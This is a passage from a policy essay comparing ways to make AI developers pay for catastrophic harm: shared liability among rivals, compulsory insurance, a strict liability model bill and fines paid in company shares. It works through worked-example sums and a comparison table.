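Suppose the imaginary developer has three rivals of the same size, and the law could take everything all four own. The $3 billion precaution would then save each company an expected $10 billion, or $40 billion in total. The four companies together would also gain from the $15 billion version, which the developer would refuse if it had only its own $1,000 billion to lose. The rivals would have good reason to inspect the developer and even help pay for its security.

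No legislature is likely to take all of a company that did nothing wrong. If each rival could lose at most 20% of its value, the three would contribute up to $600 billion, and the precaution would save them $6 billion on top of the developer's own $10 billion. The $16 billion total is still just enough to justify spending $15 billion. If the rivals could lose only their cash, the precaution would save them just $1.5 billion.

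The developer that caused the harm must not be able to pass the bill on to the others. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to charge the others only after that developer has run out of money, but victims might then have to wait for a bankruptcy to finish.

He would also make riskier companies pay more, using a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. These inputs reflect a developer's size more than its caution. Two developers with similar computing power, models and revenue would owe about the same amount even if only one tested its models properly.

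Shared liability could also encourage developers to cover for each other. A company that would owe $200 billion if a court blamed a rival has a reason to keep quiet about evidence against that rival. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law so that rivals can cooperate. The exemption would need to be narrow, or companies could use safety meetings to agree on prices. An outside regulator should also see any incident reports they share.

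### Insurance that every developer must buy

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, used existing policies to estimate that one company could get at most $20 billion of coverage. The largest policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

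Like the Texas drilling bonds, compulsory insurance would make even overconfident founders pay in advance. But cutting the chance of a $20 billion claim by one percentage point would justify a premium discount of only $200 million, which would not persuade a developer to buy a $3 billion precaution. An insurer could refuse to cover the developer without the precaution, but this would work only if the developer could not switch to a less strict insurer. That is one argument for the single specialist insurer that Trout prefers. He would also stop developers from insuring themselves through a company they own.

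Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, finds that nuclear insurance premiums are related to key measures of plant safety, which suggests that insurers take safety into account. The relationship could mean that insurance made the plants safer, or only that insurers charged safer plants less.

Trout would cap developers' liability, as Price-Anderson does for reactors, to keep insurance premiums affordable. He thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. In the example, a $200 billion cap is too low, because the $3 billion precaution breaks even only when liability reaches $300 billion. Doing less is sometimes the right choice, as with the imaginary developer's risky release.

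### The strict liability bill

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures, would make it easier for victims to win in court. They would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by claiming the model acted on its own.

If several frontier developers helped build a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. A developer that published a model's weights would also be liable for five years for foreseeable harm from versions that other people made. These rules would give developers a reason to care about who builds on their models, but not to monitor rivals whose models are unrelated to theirs.

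The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill includes no insurance requirement or shared fund to cover damages a developer cannot pay. An Illinois bill would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over mass harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, and OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Nuclear operators got their limit on liability in exchange for guaranteed compensation, which is much better for victims than a published report.

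### How the proposals compare with an equity fine

The sums in the table assume four developers, each worth $1,000 billion, before any fall in their share prices.

| Proposal | Largest sum | When victims get money | Who gains a reason to monitor | Risk of collusion or of shielding the careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity fine | $1,000 billion | After a judgment, as a fund sells the shares | The developer's shareholders and staff | Insiders can sell their shares first |
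| Shared residual liability | $1,600 billion with a 20% cap for rivals | After the responsible developer runs out of money | Rival developers | Rivals may help to hide an incident |
| Compulsory insurance | About $20 billion | Within days for urgent expenses | The insurer | An insurer that cannot judge safety charges everyone alike |
| Strict liability bill | $1,000 billion, or more if several developers built the model | After a trial or settlement | Developers whose models others build on | A developer with few assets still escapes most of the bill |

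### Paying a joint charge in shares

These proposals mostly work well with equity fines. The strict liability bill would help victims win a judgment, which the developer could pay in shares. Insurance could cover urgent expenses while a court decided how many shares to take. The main conflict is with a liability cap, because a $200 billion cap would limit an equity fine on the imaginary developer to 20% of the company.

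Equity fines would also solve a problem in Friedman's plan. He worries that bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety research or send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous company. The law could instead require the developer to give a victims' fund nearly all of its shares before its rivals paid anything. Its old owners would lose almost all of their stake, but the company could stay open.

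The rivals could pay in shares too. *Senate Hearing 107-666* addressed how to ensure that nuclear operators could afford a charge that falls due only after an accident. A rival that owed 20% of its value could issue 250 million new shares and keep its cash for safety work and suppliers. Unlike nuclear operators, it would not need to pay in installments. Victims would also own parts of four companies instead of one, so their compensation would depend less on the company that had harmed them than the compensation of PG&E's fire victims did.

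Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay. It should not repay them in shares, because its competitors would then own it and might profit from a disaster they had failed to prevent.

A joint charge in shares would probably raise less after a real catastrophe, because customers and governments might turn against every developer at once. Suppose the responsible developer's value fell to $200 billion and each rival's fell to $500 billion. Insurance would provide $20 billion, the developer's shares $200 billion and 20% stakes in its three rivals $300 billion, for a total of $520 billion. That would fully cover a $500 billion disaster, but only about a tenth of a $5,000 billion one.

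For harm beyond what the industry can pay, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer and charge developers a premium based on the risk. About $4,480 billion of harm would be uncovered for the imaginary developer, so its fair premium would be about $90 billion without the precaution and $45 billion with it. The developer could pay either amount in shares, and the $45 billion saving would easily justify spending $3 billion on the precaution. But the government would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before anything had gone wrong, while juries awarding Weil's damages for near misses would make a similar estimate afterward.
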